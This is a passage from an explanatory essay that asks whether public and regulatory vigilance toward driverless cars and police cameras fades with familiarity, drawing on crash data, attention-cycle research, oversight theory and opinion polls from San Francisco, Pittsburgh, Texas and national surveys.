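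Defenders can answer that a shared system is easier to correct. Waymo could pause freeway rides in every city at once, and a repair made after one crash can reach the whole fleet, whereas each new human driver has to learn separately not to tailgate. Defenders might add that passers-by have little chance of spotting a hidden software fault, so little is lost if the public stops looking. That second answer is persuasive about the public, but it makes specialist oversight more important. Inspectors have no good reason to stop looking for such faults after a long run of safe trips.

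### Harms that cause no crash

In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers leaves out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo says it uses this rule because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that are not hit. The rule makes the comparison fair, but it can make a car that causes crashes by stopping look safer than it is.

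Some harms involve no collision. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish how safely a car moves from how safe people are in and around it. Privacy is even less related to crash statistics. The sensors that let Waymo reconstruct its crashes in detail also record people who have never ordered a ride, and safe mileage doesn't show what happens to the recordings.

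The defenders' best reply is that the learning view doesn't require one overall level of trust. People can relax about collisions and remain wary of cameras, and the law can treat the two separately. This is right in principle, but in practice people have to keep the two questions apart. They also have much less to learn from about privacy, because a passenger knows whether the car crashed but may never find out who watched the video.

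### The cost of watching a safe system

Defenders argue that the objections must be weighed against the harm that delay would cause. By Waymo's figures, people driving 100 million miles in place of its cars would have about 310 more injury crashes, 20 of them serious or fatal. The actual harm would be smaller to the extent that robotaxis drive empty, but still large. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers can prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

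Reimer sets a different threshold, telling Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Part of the disagreement is about whether the public will tolerate early failures. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes at Uber and Cruise, so a company that expands too early could lose the benefits it hoped to provide sooner.

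The harm caused by delay is a much stronger argument against restrictions that keep safe cars off the road than against collecting evidence, because people need that evidence to relax with good reason. Individual riders learn very little about safety from their own trips. At the rates Waymo reports, someone who travels 1,000 miles has a 99.9% chance of avoiding an injury crash in one of its cars and a 99.6% chance with an average human driver. Growing support for robotaxis in San Francisco is therefore weak evidence that people there have learned how safe the cars are.

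The evidence is also weaker than the size of Waymo's record suggests. Companies do not have to publish their mileage, and NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in 2025. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their cars crash per mile. Trusting every robotaxi because of Waymo's record therefore means guessing about the other companies.

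## The case that attention fades quickly but returns when something goes wrong

According to the alarm view, people can ignore a technology for years and still control it, as long as they respond when it fails. Supporters of this view can accept most of the evidence that vigilance erodes. People may well stop noticing cameras and robotaxis, but they also stop noticing smoke detectors, which work just as well when ignored.

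### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, is the best-known account of how public attention rises and falls. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) excerpts it at length. Downs argued that interest in most domestic problems goes through five stages, which depend less on changes in the problem than on how the public and the media react to it.

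In the pre-problem stage, a bad situation alarms some experts but few other people notice it. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public takes an interest. A dramatic event then brings on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are frightened but also confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Downs's example was the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from things that benefit millions of people, such as the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. A newer problem is usually competing for their attention by then. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

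This final stage matters most for the alarm view because, as Downs observed, institutions created while interest was high almost always survive its decline. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty, was still running programmes after poverty had ceased to be a central public issue. Problems that have been through the cycle also get more attention on average than problems the public has never discovered. A scare can therefore raise oversight permanently, the reverse of the ratchet that Hartzog and colleagues describe for privacy.

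Later research gives this some support. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that government reorganization peaked at the same time as public concern about an issue, or just after. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that few people still named pollution when asked about the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted. Attention had faded much more than concern, so the public would still have cared if a new disaster had occurred.

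Downs was less hopeful than the alarm view requires, because he thought problems usually faded from public attention while still largely unresolved. He expected the cycle mainly where a problem hurts a minority, arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and is not exciting or no longer is. Police cameras fit this description well because few people are wrongly stopped, many others believe the cameras protect them, and there is seldom anything to see. Robotaxis fit it less well because crashes are dramatic.

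### Why legislators prefer alarms to patrols

A 1946 US law requires congressional committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies they oversee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Scholars later complained that Congress was neglecting this duty. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that these critics were looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

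McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies' activities on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organized groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

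An invented example shows why alarms, such as passenger complaints, are attractive. Suppose a robotaxi company runs a million trips a year and 100 of them go wrong. An inspector who reviews a random 1% of trips has to check 10,000 recordings and has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad trip. If each of the 100 affected passengers has a 5% chance of complaining, the regulator has a 99% chance of receiving at least one complaint and only about five to read. But if passengers can't detect the fault, such as a microphone that keeps recording when it should be off, the regulator receives no complaints, while the inspector still has a 63% chance of finding a bad trip.

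Legislators also have political reasons to prefer alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want credit from potential supporters. Members who patrolled would spend much of their time on decisions that hadn't harmed those supporters, and would miss many that had. An alarm brings them an aggrieved constituent to help, and the complainant does much of the work of finding the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms would usually make agencies more faithful to the law. Laws often state their goals so vaguely that an inspector can't easily tell what counts as a violation, but complaints point to specific cases and people.

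This argument explains well why a sensible legislature might watch so little. It gives less reason to think the public is well protected, because legislators have most reason to answer complaints from people whose support they want. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that even after a complaint, individual legislators still have to decide whether to intervene with an agency, and that researchers knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures that produce complaints.

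### How long an alarm lasts

Online records give some idea of how long officials have before the public moves on. In *Dynamics and biases of online attention*, García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016) measured how attention to aircraft crashes faded by tracking daily page views of 206 English and 80 Spanish Wikipedia articles for 50 days after the peak. They fitted three connected straight lines to each article's views on a logarithmic scale, estimating from the data where the lines met. The first line, which fell steeply, typically ended after three to ten days.

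The number of deaths had no detectable effect on how fast attention fell or how long this first phase lasted. It affected peak attention only in crashes that killed about 40 people or more. Among smaller crashes in the English edition, those with more deaths did not draw more readers.

The airline's home region also made a large difference. After adjusting for the number of deaths, García-Gavilanes and colleagues estimated that a crash by a North American airline drew about 47 times as many views in English as one by an African airline. In Spanish, crashes by Latin American airlines had a similar advantage over those by African airlines. The estimates are rough, since deaths and region together explained only 28% of the variation in the English figures, but they suggest that public alarm may depend as much on who was involved as on how much harm was done. Since no robotaxi crash has killed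 close to 40 people, the publicity each one gets may be a poor guide to its seriousness.

In the two-phase model by Igarashi and colleagues, attention falls rapidly at first and then slowly. At the median rates for the 43 aviation accidents in their data, the rapid part has a half-life of about a day and a half, so only about 1% is left after ten days. The slow part drops by about 19% between day 10 and day 20, and by another 19% between day 20 and day 40.

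Igarashi and colleagues interpret the two parts as two groups of readers, one with temporary interest and one with lasting interest. If they are right, most of the audience leaves within two weeks but some people remain, perhaps including those who will later write to a regulator or attend a hearing. However, the researchers had only daily totals rather than records of individual readers, so the two groups are an assumption of the model.

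A new failure can also revive interest in old ones. In *The memory remains* (2017), García-Gavilanes, Yasseri and two colleagues found that a new air crash sent readers to Wikipedia articles about earlier crashes. On average, the extra views of those older articles added up to 1.4 times the views of the new one. This is some of the best evidence for the alarm view, because it suggests that each failure makes people look again at earlier ones. But Wikipedia makes this unusually easy by linking crashes to one another, and people who read about an old crash don't necessarily demand that anyone act on it.

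These studies also leave out failures that drew little or no public attention. Igarashi and colleagues excluded events whose articles never reached 1,000 views in a day, and a failure that nobody notices has no article at all. The results show how quickly people forget failures they have heard about, but don't measure how many failures reach the public.

### From a brief scare to lasting oversight

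A week or two is very little time for a legislature to act. The alarm view therefore holds only if officials keep working after the public has stopped paying attention. A case involving NHTSA, which now collects robotaxi crash reports, shows how they can.

In the summer of 2000, Americans learned that faulty Firestone tyres had caused more than 100 deaths over several years. The three main television networks ran 110 evening news stories about the tyres between July and September, according to Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*. That year Congress ordered NHTSA to build a system by mid-2002 to collect manufacturers' data on accident claims, so that it could find defects sooner. The agency, under new and more industry-friendly leaders, was slow to act. In 2002, members of a House subcommittee sharply criticized the agency's head at a hearing. NHTSA finished the first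 phase nine months later and issued the first recall based on the data two years after that.

The data system outlasted the brief scare and gave NHTSA a way to look for defects before they became news, so in this case an alarm led to something like routine monitoring. But more than 100 people had died before the alarm drew a response, and the law might have achieved little if the subcommittee had not returned to the subject after public interest faded.

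To test whether hearings usually make a difference, Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency) and newspaper editorials. Problems that received a congressional hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur the next year than similar problems that did not. Committees choose which problems to take up, so their choices may still explain part of the difference.

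The data also suggest that alarms depend on patrols more than the alarm view implies. Inspectors general and government auditors look for problems whether or not anyone has complained. Some of the hearings Feinstein counted may have resulted as much from their routine work as from public outcry.

Feinstein also found that committees avoid some hearings for strategic reasons. A committee can criticize an agency, but only the full Congress can change the law, so a committee may stay silent if it fears that a hearing would lead to changes it opposes. The subcommittee that pressed NHTSA about tyres also had authority over the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it held no hearing on the commission in the same year, although consumer groups were criticizing the commission heavily.

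Alarms can also make regulators overreact. A regulator who acts within weeks of a shocking crash, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, may have to decide before anyone knows how typical the crash was. Defenders of the learning view would add that a long suspension could keep a safer kind of car off the road. The alarm view depends on officials being able to respond quickly and then correct their response as evidence comes in, after most of the public has stopped watching.

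### Are driverless cars disappearing from the news?

Public attention can return after a failure only if journalists still report failures once the technology is no longer new. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the world's news for incidents in which AI caused harm and hazards that could have done so. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a share of the total, some have come and gone, and others have declined.

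According to a secondary account of the study, driverless cars were in decline. They made up nearly 18% of incidents in 2022 but under 8% in 2025. That looks like fading attention. Over the same period, however, the number of incidents of all kinds rose from 92 to 324 a month, and multiplying the shares by the totals gives a different result:

| | All AI incidents per month | Driverless cars' share | Driverless car incidents per month |
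|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 92 | about 18% | about 17 |
| 2025 | 324 | about 8% | about 26 |

On these figures, journalists reported about 50% more driverless car incidents in 2025 than in 2022. Driverless cars' share of reported AI incidents fell because other AI stories grew faster, but it would have had to fall to about 5% before the number of driverless car incidents stopped rising. TIME describes a similar change, in which deepfakes overtook driverless cars and facial recognition in reports of AI incidents.

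The rise in reported incidents does not mean that journalists became more watchful. Driverless cars covered far more miles in 2025 than in 2022, so reported incidents per mile almost certainly fell. The cars may have become safer, as the learning view would predict, or editors may have stopped thinking minor collisions were worth a story. The monitor's data can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes only incidents that reach the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of all incidents. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, which makes comparisons between 2022 and 2025 less certain.

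The monitor also counts all the articles about one event as a single incident, so a crash that fills front pages for a week counts the same as one that gets a paragraph in a local paper. If coverage of each crash shrank while crashes became more common, the count would rise even as most readers heard less about them.

For AI as a whole, the OECD's monitor page says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while a January conference talk (OECD, 2026) described the rate as stable. The number of reported incidents has grown, so a stable or falling share doesn't suggest that journalists have turned away from AI's failures, only that failures aren't taking up more of the coverage.

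The growing number of incidents is another problem for the alarm view. If each incident holds people's attention for about a week, about 21 were competing for it at any time in 2022 and about 75 in 2025. Downs thought that newer problems push older ones out of public attention, and incidents arrived more than three times as fast in 2025 as in 2022. A robotaxi crash that would have led the news in 2022 may now compete with a deepfake scandal and a chatbot lawsuit.

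### Harms that set off no alarm

People usually complain only when the harm is visible, the victim can be identified, and someone has enough to gain by complaining. Harms from the three technologies meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Harm | Can people see it? | Does a victim know? | Does anyone gain by complaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi injures a cyclist | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a claim for damages |
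| Police stop the wrong person after a facial recognition alert | Yes | Usually, but perhaps not that software was the cause | Sometimes |
| A drone films a private garden | Often | Perhaps, but not who is flying it | Little, without a name to complain about |
| A police officer looks up a former partner in number-plate records | No | Rarely | Yes, if the victim finds out |
| A police force adds a new use to its cameras | Rarely | There may be no single victim | Mainly campaign groups |
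| A hidden software fault could stop a whole robotaxi fleet | No | There is no victim yet | Perhaps an employee, at some personal risk |

Crashes are the failures most likely to bring attention back, and surveillance abuses are much less likely to because the person harmed often does not know about them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case of a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a number-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. He pleaded guilty to illegally searching police databases. He had also contacted the woman thousands of times, which she would almost certainly have noticed, whereas if he had only searched the records, she would have had nothing to complain about.

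Hidden misuse can still cause an outcry once someone uncovers it, and some American cities have cancelled their number-plate camera contracts after such revelations. But to uncover it, someone has to check who searched the records and why, which is closer to routine inspection than to waiting for complaints.

Other harms are spread too thinly for any one person to complain about. Suppose a new use of street cameras deprives each of 500,000 residents of privacy they value at £1. The total loss is £500,000, but no resident has a good reason to spend an afternoon complaining about £1. Campaign groups can complain on everyone's behalf, and McCubbins and Schwartz counted on organized groups to do much of this.

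Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely. This matters for driverless cars because states decide much of what the cars may do on the road. The press watches California's regulators closely, but a similar decision in a smaller state might go almost unnoticed. According to the AI Incident Database, readers' interests may also influence which AI incidents are reported, and a camera that is quietly given a new function interests readers less than a car that hits someone.

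Rare disasters are the hardest case for the alarm view. Frequent small failures give plenty of warning, but a rare, large-scale failure may do its damage before there is any. The Apollo Go failure in Wuhan, for example, affected cars across the city at once.

Supporters of this view can reply that disasters often follow smaller faults, and that companies could be required to report those faults, which would alert regulators even when nobody is hurt. Regulators would still have to take the reports seriously. NASA had years of warnings about the shuttle's O-rings, but each safe return made the risk easier to accept.

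## Does living with driverless cars make people less concerned?

San Francisco residents have shared their streets with driverless cars for longer than most Americans. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls that asked the city's voters whether driverless vehicles should be allowed to operate and carry passengers there.

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
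| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose from 44% to 67%, and most of the fall in opposition was among people who had been strongly opposed. The polls were 22 months apart, so the half-life of strong opposition is

h = 22 × ln 2 / ln(35/16) ≈ 19.5 months

This figure is rough. The first poll reached only 458 voters and the second 802, so the half-life could be anywhere from about 15 to 26 months from sampling error alone. If a tenth of voters would stay strongly opposed whatever happened, the half-life would be shorter, about 11 months, because opposition above that level fell from 25 percentage points to 6.

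The timing of the first poll is a bigger problem, because it came at a peak of controversy. In August 2023 a state agency was about to decide whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could run paid driverless services across the whole city, day and night. The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that the leaders of the city's transport, fire and planning departments opposed a rapid expansion, complaining that the cars tied up traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. According to TechHQ's *Driverless just a drive by?* (2023), a group of driverless cars froze and blocked traffic on a concert night, and the crowd at another event booed Waymo as a sponsor. GrowSF's pollsters began calling about five weeks after the agency's vote. Some of the later rise in support may be a return to what people thought before the row, which neither poll measured.

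The cars on the road also changed. Cruise lost its driverless permits a few weeks after the first poll and never returned to carrying passengers in the city, so voters in 2025 were mostly judging Waymo. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise. Concern about driverless cars can fall in a city because the company people trusted least has stopped operating there.

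GrowSF is an advocacy group that endorses candidates and describes some opponents of the cars as "anti-technology activists". But a professional polling firm, FM3, ran both surveys, and the results are easier to trust than GrowSF's explanation of them. GrowSF says the cars' performance won over their most vocal critics, but the surveys used separate samples, so they can't show who changed their minds. Among the 539 supporters in 2025, 30% said they supported the cars because they were safer than human driving, and another 16% because they were safer than ride-shares. Those answers fit the learning view, although people who like the cars for their convenience might also cite safety to a pollster.

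A change in the city's politics probably explains little of the rise in support. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll, which Mass Transit republished, 25% of self-described progressives called self-driving cars a good thing, compared with 54% of moderates. If one voter in ten had switched from progressive to moderate between the GrowSF polls, and their views of the cars had changed to match, support would have risen by about 3 points, far less than the actual rise of 23 points.

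The Chronicle's poll also came months after a serious failure in December 2025, when a power cut left hundreds of Waymos stuck at intersections because they could not handle unlit traffic lights. Of the 1,077 registered voters polled, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% took a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings. The city had clearly not turned against the cars. But the poll can't show whether the power cut reduced support, because GrowSF's earlier poll, which found 67% support, offered no "mixed" answer. Without that option, support in the Chronicle's poll could have been anywhere from 42% to 81%, depending on how the voters with mixed feelings answered, and GrowSF's figure falls within that range.

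### The rest of the country

National opinion has not followed San Francisco's. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's surveys from 2019 to 2025, American drivers' trust in Level 2 systems rose, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Every concern the surveys measured about Level 2 declined, but most concerns about the higher levels showed no clear trend. Drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in a Level 5 robotaxi, bus or private car, and more comfortable only with Level 5 subways and trains.

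By 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system might malfunction, compared with 81% for Level 5. For hacking, the figures were 36% and 68%.

These results suggest that contact with automation matters more than time. Over the same period, most people's contact grew only with Level 2. Most newer cars can now keep to their lane and adjust their speed, so millions of drivers have used such a system, but most Americans know robotaxis mainly from the news. San Franciscans see thousands of uneventful robotaxi trips as well as the occasional blocked street, while people in towns without robotaxis hear mostly about the blocked streets. The AAA Foundation suspects that news coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes has contributed to doubts about the higher levels of automation.

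Other explanations are possible. People may like Level 2 systems because a human stays in charge. Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere at any time, does not exist, so people's answers about it may be a poor guide to their views on the robotaxis already on the road. Drivers who buy cars with Level 2 systems may also have trusted automation beforehand. That could help explain why AAA, the motoring organization that founded the AAA Foundation, found in 2016 that drivers trusted semi-autonomous features much more after using them, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The finding came from comparing people who owned such cars with people who did not.

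Part of the Level 2 result also looks more like fading vigilance than learning, because people seem to have become less concerned about a danger that grows with use. One of the concerns that declined was that drivers would rely on the system too much, but in the Volvo trial, the drivers who had been least distracted at first became much more distracted within a month.

The AAA Foundation also asked its 316 repeat respondents which level they would be most comfortable owning, and their answers support the national trend. More than half of those who first chose Level 4 or Level 5 later chose a lower level. But people who start at either end of the scale, Level 0 or Level 5, can move in only one direction, so the totals are a fairer guide. By the Foundation's figures, 54 people moved out of Levels 4 and 5 and 27 moved in, so the number preferring them fell from 107 to 80. The number preferring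 Level 2 rose from 76 to 100.

YouGov, a polling company, has asked Americans the same questions about driverless cars several times. Its late 2024 survey found warmer attitudes than in September 2023, when GrowSF did its first San Francisco poll, so some of San Francisco's recovery may have been part of a national one. National attitudes then seem to have stopped improving between the 2024 survey and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

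| | Late 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about the use of driverless cars | 70% | 69% |
| Enthusiastic about their development | 35% | 32% |
| Support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 32% | 31% |
| Would definitely or probably ride in one | 37% | 32% |
| Would feel unsafe as a pedestrian near them | 66% | 62% |

Each survey had about 1,110 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so any of these differences could be due to chance. In May 2026, only 7% of Americans thought riding in a driverless car was safer than riding with an average driver, while 65% thought it was less safe.

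Greater knowledge does not seem to have raised confidence in self-driving vehicles much. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), by the market research company JD Power, reports that 58% of consumers could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024. The company's confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100 over the same period, up from 37 in 2023.

Too few Americans have ridden in a driverless car for direct experience to change the national figures much yet. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, which found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. Of those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Even if riding had caused the whole 35-point difference, it would have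 raised the national share of comfortable adults by less than 2 points, because only one adult in 20 had done it.

### Who gets into a driverless car

Riding probably did not cause the whole difference. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car* and found that about 7% had ridden in one. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those 65 and older. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education or an associate degree, and riders were also more likely to be men and have high incomes. Young people, men, graduates and people with higher incomes were also more comfortable with self-driving cars in general, so riders largely come from groups one would expect to like the cars already.

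JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) found that in August 2024, 76% of robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle. The figure was 34% among people who had seen robotaxis in their own city but had not ridden in one, and 20% among the general population without that experience.

The 42-point gap between riders and their neighbours reflects both the effect of the ride and who chooses to take one. JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) describes riders as early adopters of new technology. Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* reports that in that earlier study, 51% of riders said they had high trust in the technology both before and after the ride, 47% said they had gained trust and 2% said they had lost it. A ride therefore seems to reassure many people, but about half the riders already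 trusted the technology. The sample was also small. JD Power (2023) surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, some of whom had only seen a robotaxi.

The 14-point gap between people in cities with robotaxis and the general population is more relevant to public vigilance, since most people who encounter robotaxis are not riding in them. But those residents may have been more open to robotaxis before the cars arrived. The survey also excluded residents who had neither ridden in a robotaxi nor seen one, so it may have missed people who had stopped noticing the cars, whom a study of fading attention needs to include.

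*Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) describes a similar gap in a survey of more than 3,000 people published in January 2026. In areas that Waymo served, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas were willing to let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. The article's title implies a change over time, which a single survey can't show. The same research project found that 32% of New York City residents were interested in riding in a robotaxi, according to City & State's *Poll* (2026). That is close to YouGov's national figure, as one might expect in a city where people could not yet hail one.

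The presence of driverless cars in Los Angeles has not been enough to make most residents consider them safe. In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026), only 9% of 1,280 county residents rated driverless ride-hailing as safe or very safe from accidents, although Waymo was already operating there. The cars' novelty may not be the main reason, because only 12% said the same of Uber and Lyft, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most residents also had little direct experience of driverless cars, as only 5% had used a driverless service in the past year.

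The same residents rated driverless cars more highly for safety from harassment and crime. Among women, 21% considered them safe in that respect, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. People can evidently trust a robotaxi in one way and distrust it in another, which must be possible if the learning view is correct.

The clearest sign that familiarity can make people more discerning comes from a Texas poll by the advocacy group SAVE-US. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo had carried passengers in Austin before it served the other two cities. Yet people in Austin were also the most opposed to Tesla's robotaxi service, with 73% saying it should not operate, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas. If familiarity simply reduced concern, people in Austin should have been the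 least opposed to Tesla's service too. But SAVE-US campaigns for stricter safety rules, and opinions of Tesla may reflect opinions of its chief executive, Elon Musk.

### Pittsburgh and the death in Tempe

Pittsburgh had self-driving test cars, with human safety drivers on board, years before most cities. Bike Pittsburgh, a cycling and walking group, surveyed people about them in 2017 and 2019. Its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) reports that the share who had encountered one while cycling rose from 35% to 53%, and the share who had encountered one on foot rose from 46% to 61%. Approval of the city as a testing ground barely changed, with about 70% approving and 19% disapproving.

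People also got used to meeting the cars. In 2017 many had found the cars' cautious driving unpredictable and disorienting, but by 2019 people overwhelmingly used words like "unremarkable". Over the same period, the share who said they followed news about autonomous vehicles to a large or moderate extent rose from 59% to 73%. Because people paid less attention to the cars on the street but more attention to news about them, a study that measured only one of these would have been misleading.

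Between the two surveys, in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 about 60% of Bike Pittsburgh's respondents said her death had not changed their opinion of sharing the road with autonomous vehicles. Another 37% said it had made their opinion more negative, and nearly 3% said more positive.

Approval of testing held steady even though more than a third of respondents became more negative. In written comments, many people blamed Uber and how it handled the death rather than the technology, which may explain the difference. Uber had also suspended its road tests after the crash, and most encounters in Pittsburgh were then with cars from another company, Argo AI. As in San Francisco after Cruise left, the public was no longer judging the same mix of cars.

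These results come from people who chose to answer. Bike Pittsburgh recruited them through its website, its email list and news articles, and nearly half said they were members. It received 1,119 responses in 2017 and 795 in 2019, and did not track the same people from one survey to the next. Surveys about a particular trial can have the same weakness. The City of Toronto found positive views of an earlier automated vehicle trial among nearly 300 respondents, but only 35% of them lived in the area it served.

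National surveys show a stronger reaction to the death in Tempe. In AAA's polls, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the next spring, Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. It was still 71% in the 2019 survey, according to Cars.com's *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* Other crashes were also in the news at the time, so the increase cannot all be attributed to Tempe. Since 75% had been afraid in early 2016, the crashes may have mostly revived an earlier fear.

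The slow decline in fear still matters for the alarm view, because concern about a failure can long outlast attention to it. Most public attention to an air crash fades within days, but most of the increase in fear after Tempe lasted for many months. Officials who act after the headlines have gone may therefore still have public support.

Pittsburgh's cyclists and pedestrians had more contact with the cars than the average American and seem to have been less shaken by the crash. That fits the idea that a single crash changes people's opinions less when they have had many ordinary encounters with the cars. It is equally possible that people who answer a cycling group's survey already had settled views about cars and drivers. In both surveys, respondents felt safer around autonomous vehicles than around human drivers.

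### Accepting the cars and wanting them regulated

People may support driverless cars without wanting less oversight of them. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 71% of Americans wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, including 49% who wanted much more regulation. Only 6% wanted less.

The regional figures suggest that greater familiarity with driverless cars reduces strong support for more regulation more than it reduces overall support. Batur and Pendyala found that riding in driverless cars was most common in the West. According to YouGov, 64% of people there were worried about driverless cars, compared with 74% in the Northeast. But 69% of Westerners still wanted more regulation, not far below the Northeast's 77%. The gap was wider for much more regulation, which 39% wanted in the West and 55% in the Northeast. These comparisons are rough because there were only about 200 to 250 respondents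 in each region.

Age differences were much larger. Among people aged 65 and over, 87% wanted more regulation, compared with 53% of those under 30. If young people keep that attitude as they get older, public demand for oversight could fall without anyone changing their mind. Or they may become more cautious with age, in which case little would change. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

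People can evidently accept driverless cars and still want oversight, and they are especially keen for regulators to receive information. In the SAVE-US poll, between 80% and 83% of respondents in the three Texas cities wanted companies to report every collision to government agencies. Bike Pittsburgh's respondents overwhelmingly supported mandatory reporting of safety incidents in 2019, although they were evenly divided over a 25-mile-per-hour limit. Batur and Pendyala found that about three-quarters of Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

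People may also use a service more while thinking less of the company behind it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose. A regulator could therefore be wrong to take growing ridership as a sign of growing trust.

None of these surveys shows whether people would notice a fault or do anything about it. Reporting a near miss takes more effort than telling a pollster that companies should report their collisions, and it requires somewhere to send the report. Bike Pittsburgh found that cyclists had no obvious place to report a close call with a test car if the incident did not warrant a police report, so it created its own form. Without a way to report these incidents, a city could wrongly take a lack of complaints to mean that the cars were causing no problems.

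### How a study could settle the question

The best evidence would come from surveying the same people before and after robotaxis launch in their city, and comparing them with people in similar cities without robotaxis. If concern fell by 15 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, the launch would account for about 10 points of the drop, assuming that concern would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

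A poll of Londoners could provide a baseline for measuring whether concern falls once driverless cars arrive. In June 2026, before any commercial service had begun in the UK, YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). It found that 29% supported driverless passenger vehicles in the city and 42% opposed them (London Assembly, *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs*, 2026). Concern has plenty of room to fall, since YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy. Surveying the same Londoners again after a launch would give a true before-and-after comparison, and surveying people in another British city would help separate the effect of the cars from that of national news.

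To measure the effect of riding, researchers could give free rides by lottery. Imagine that 1,000 residents win vouchers and another 1,000 do not. After six months, 40% of the winners and 10% of the others have taken a ride, and 36% of the winners and 30% of the others say they feel comfortable in a driverless car. Then

effect of riding = (36 − 30) / (40 − 10) = 0.2

or 20 percentage points among people who rode because of the voucher. Chance decides who gets the offer, so people who already like the cars can't distort the result by volunteering. The calculation does assume that a voucher makes people more comfortable only by getting them to ride.

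The study would also need to measure vigilance directly. Researchers could show people short videos of robotaxis, some showing a traffic violation, and record who noticed it and who knew where to report it. Repeating the test over two years would show whether people were getting worse at spotting faults or only becoming less uneasy.

Austin would be a good place to study this because Waymo and Tesla both operate there. Researchers could check whether people's vigilance towards each service followed its safety record and, if either had a serious failure during the study, whether people began noticing and reporting faults again.

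## Do regulators of driverless cars relax as the public does?

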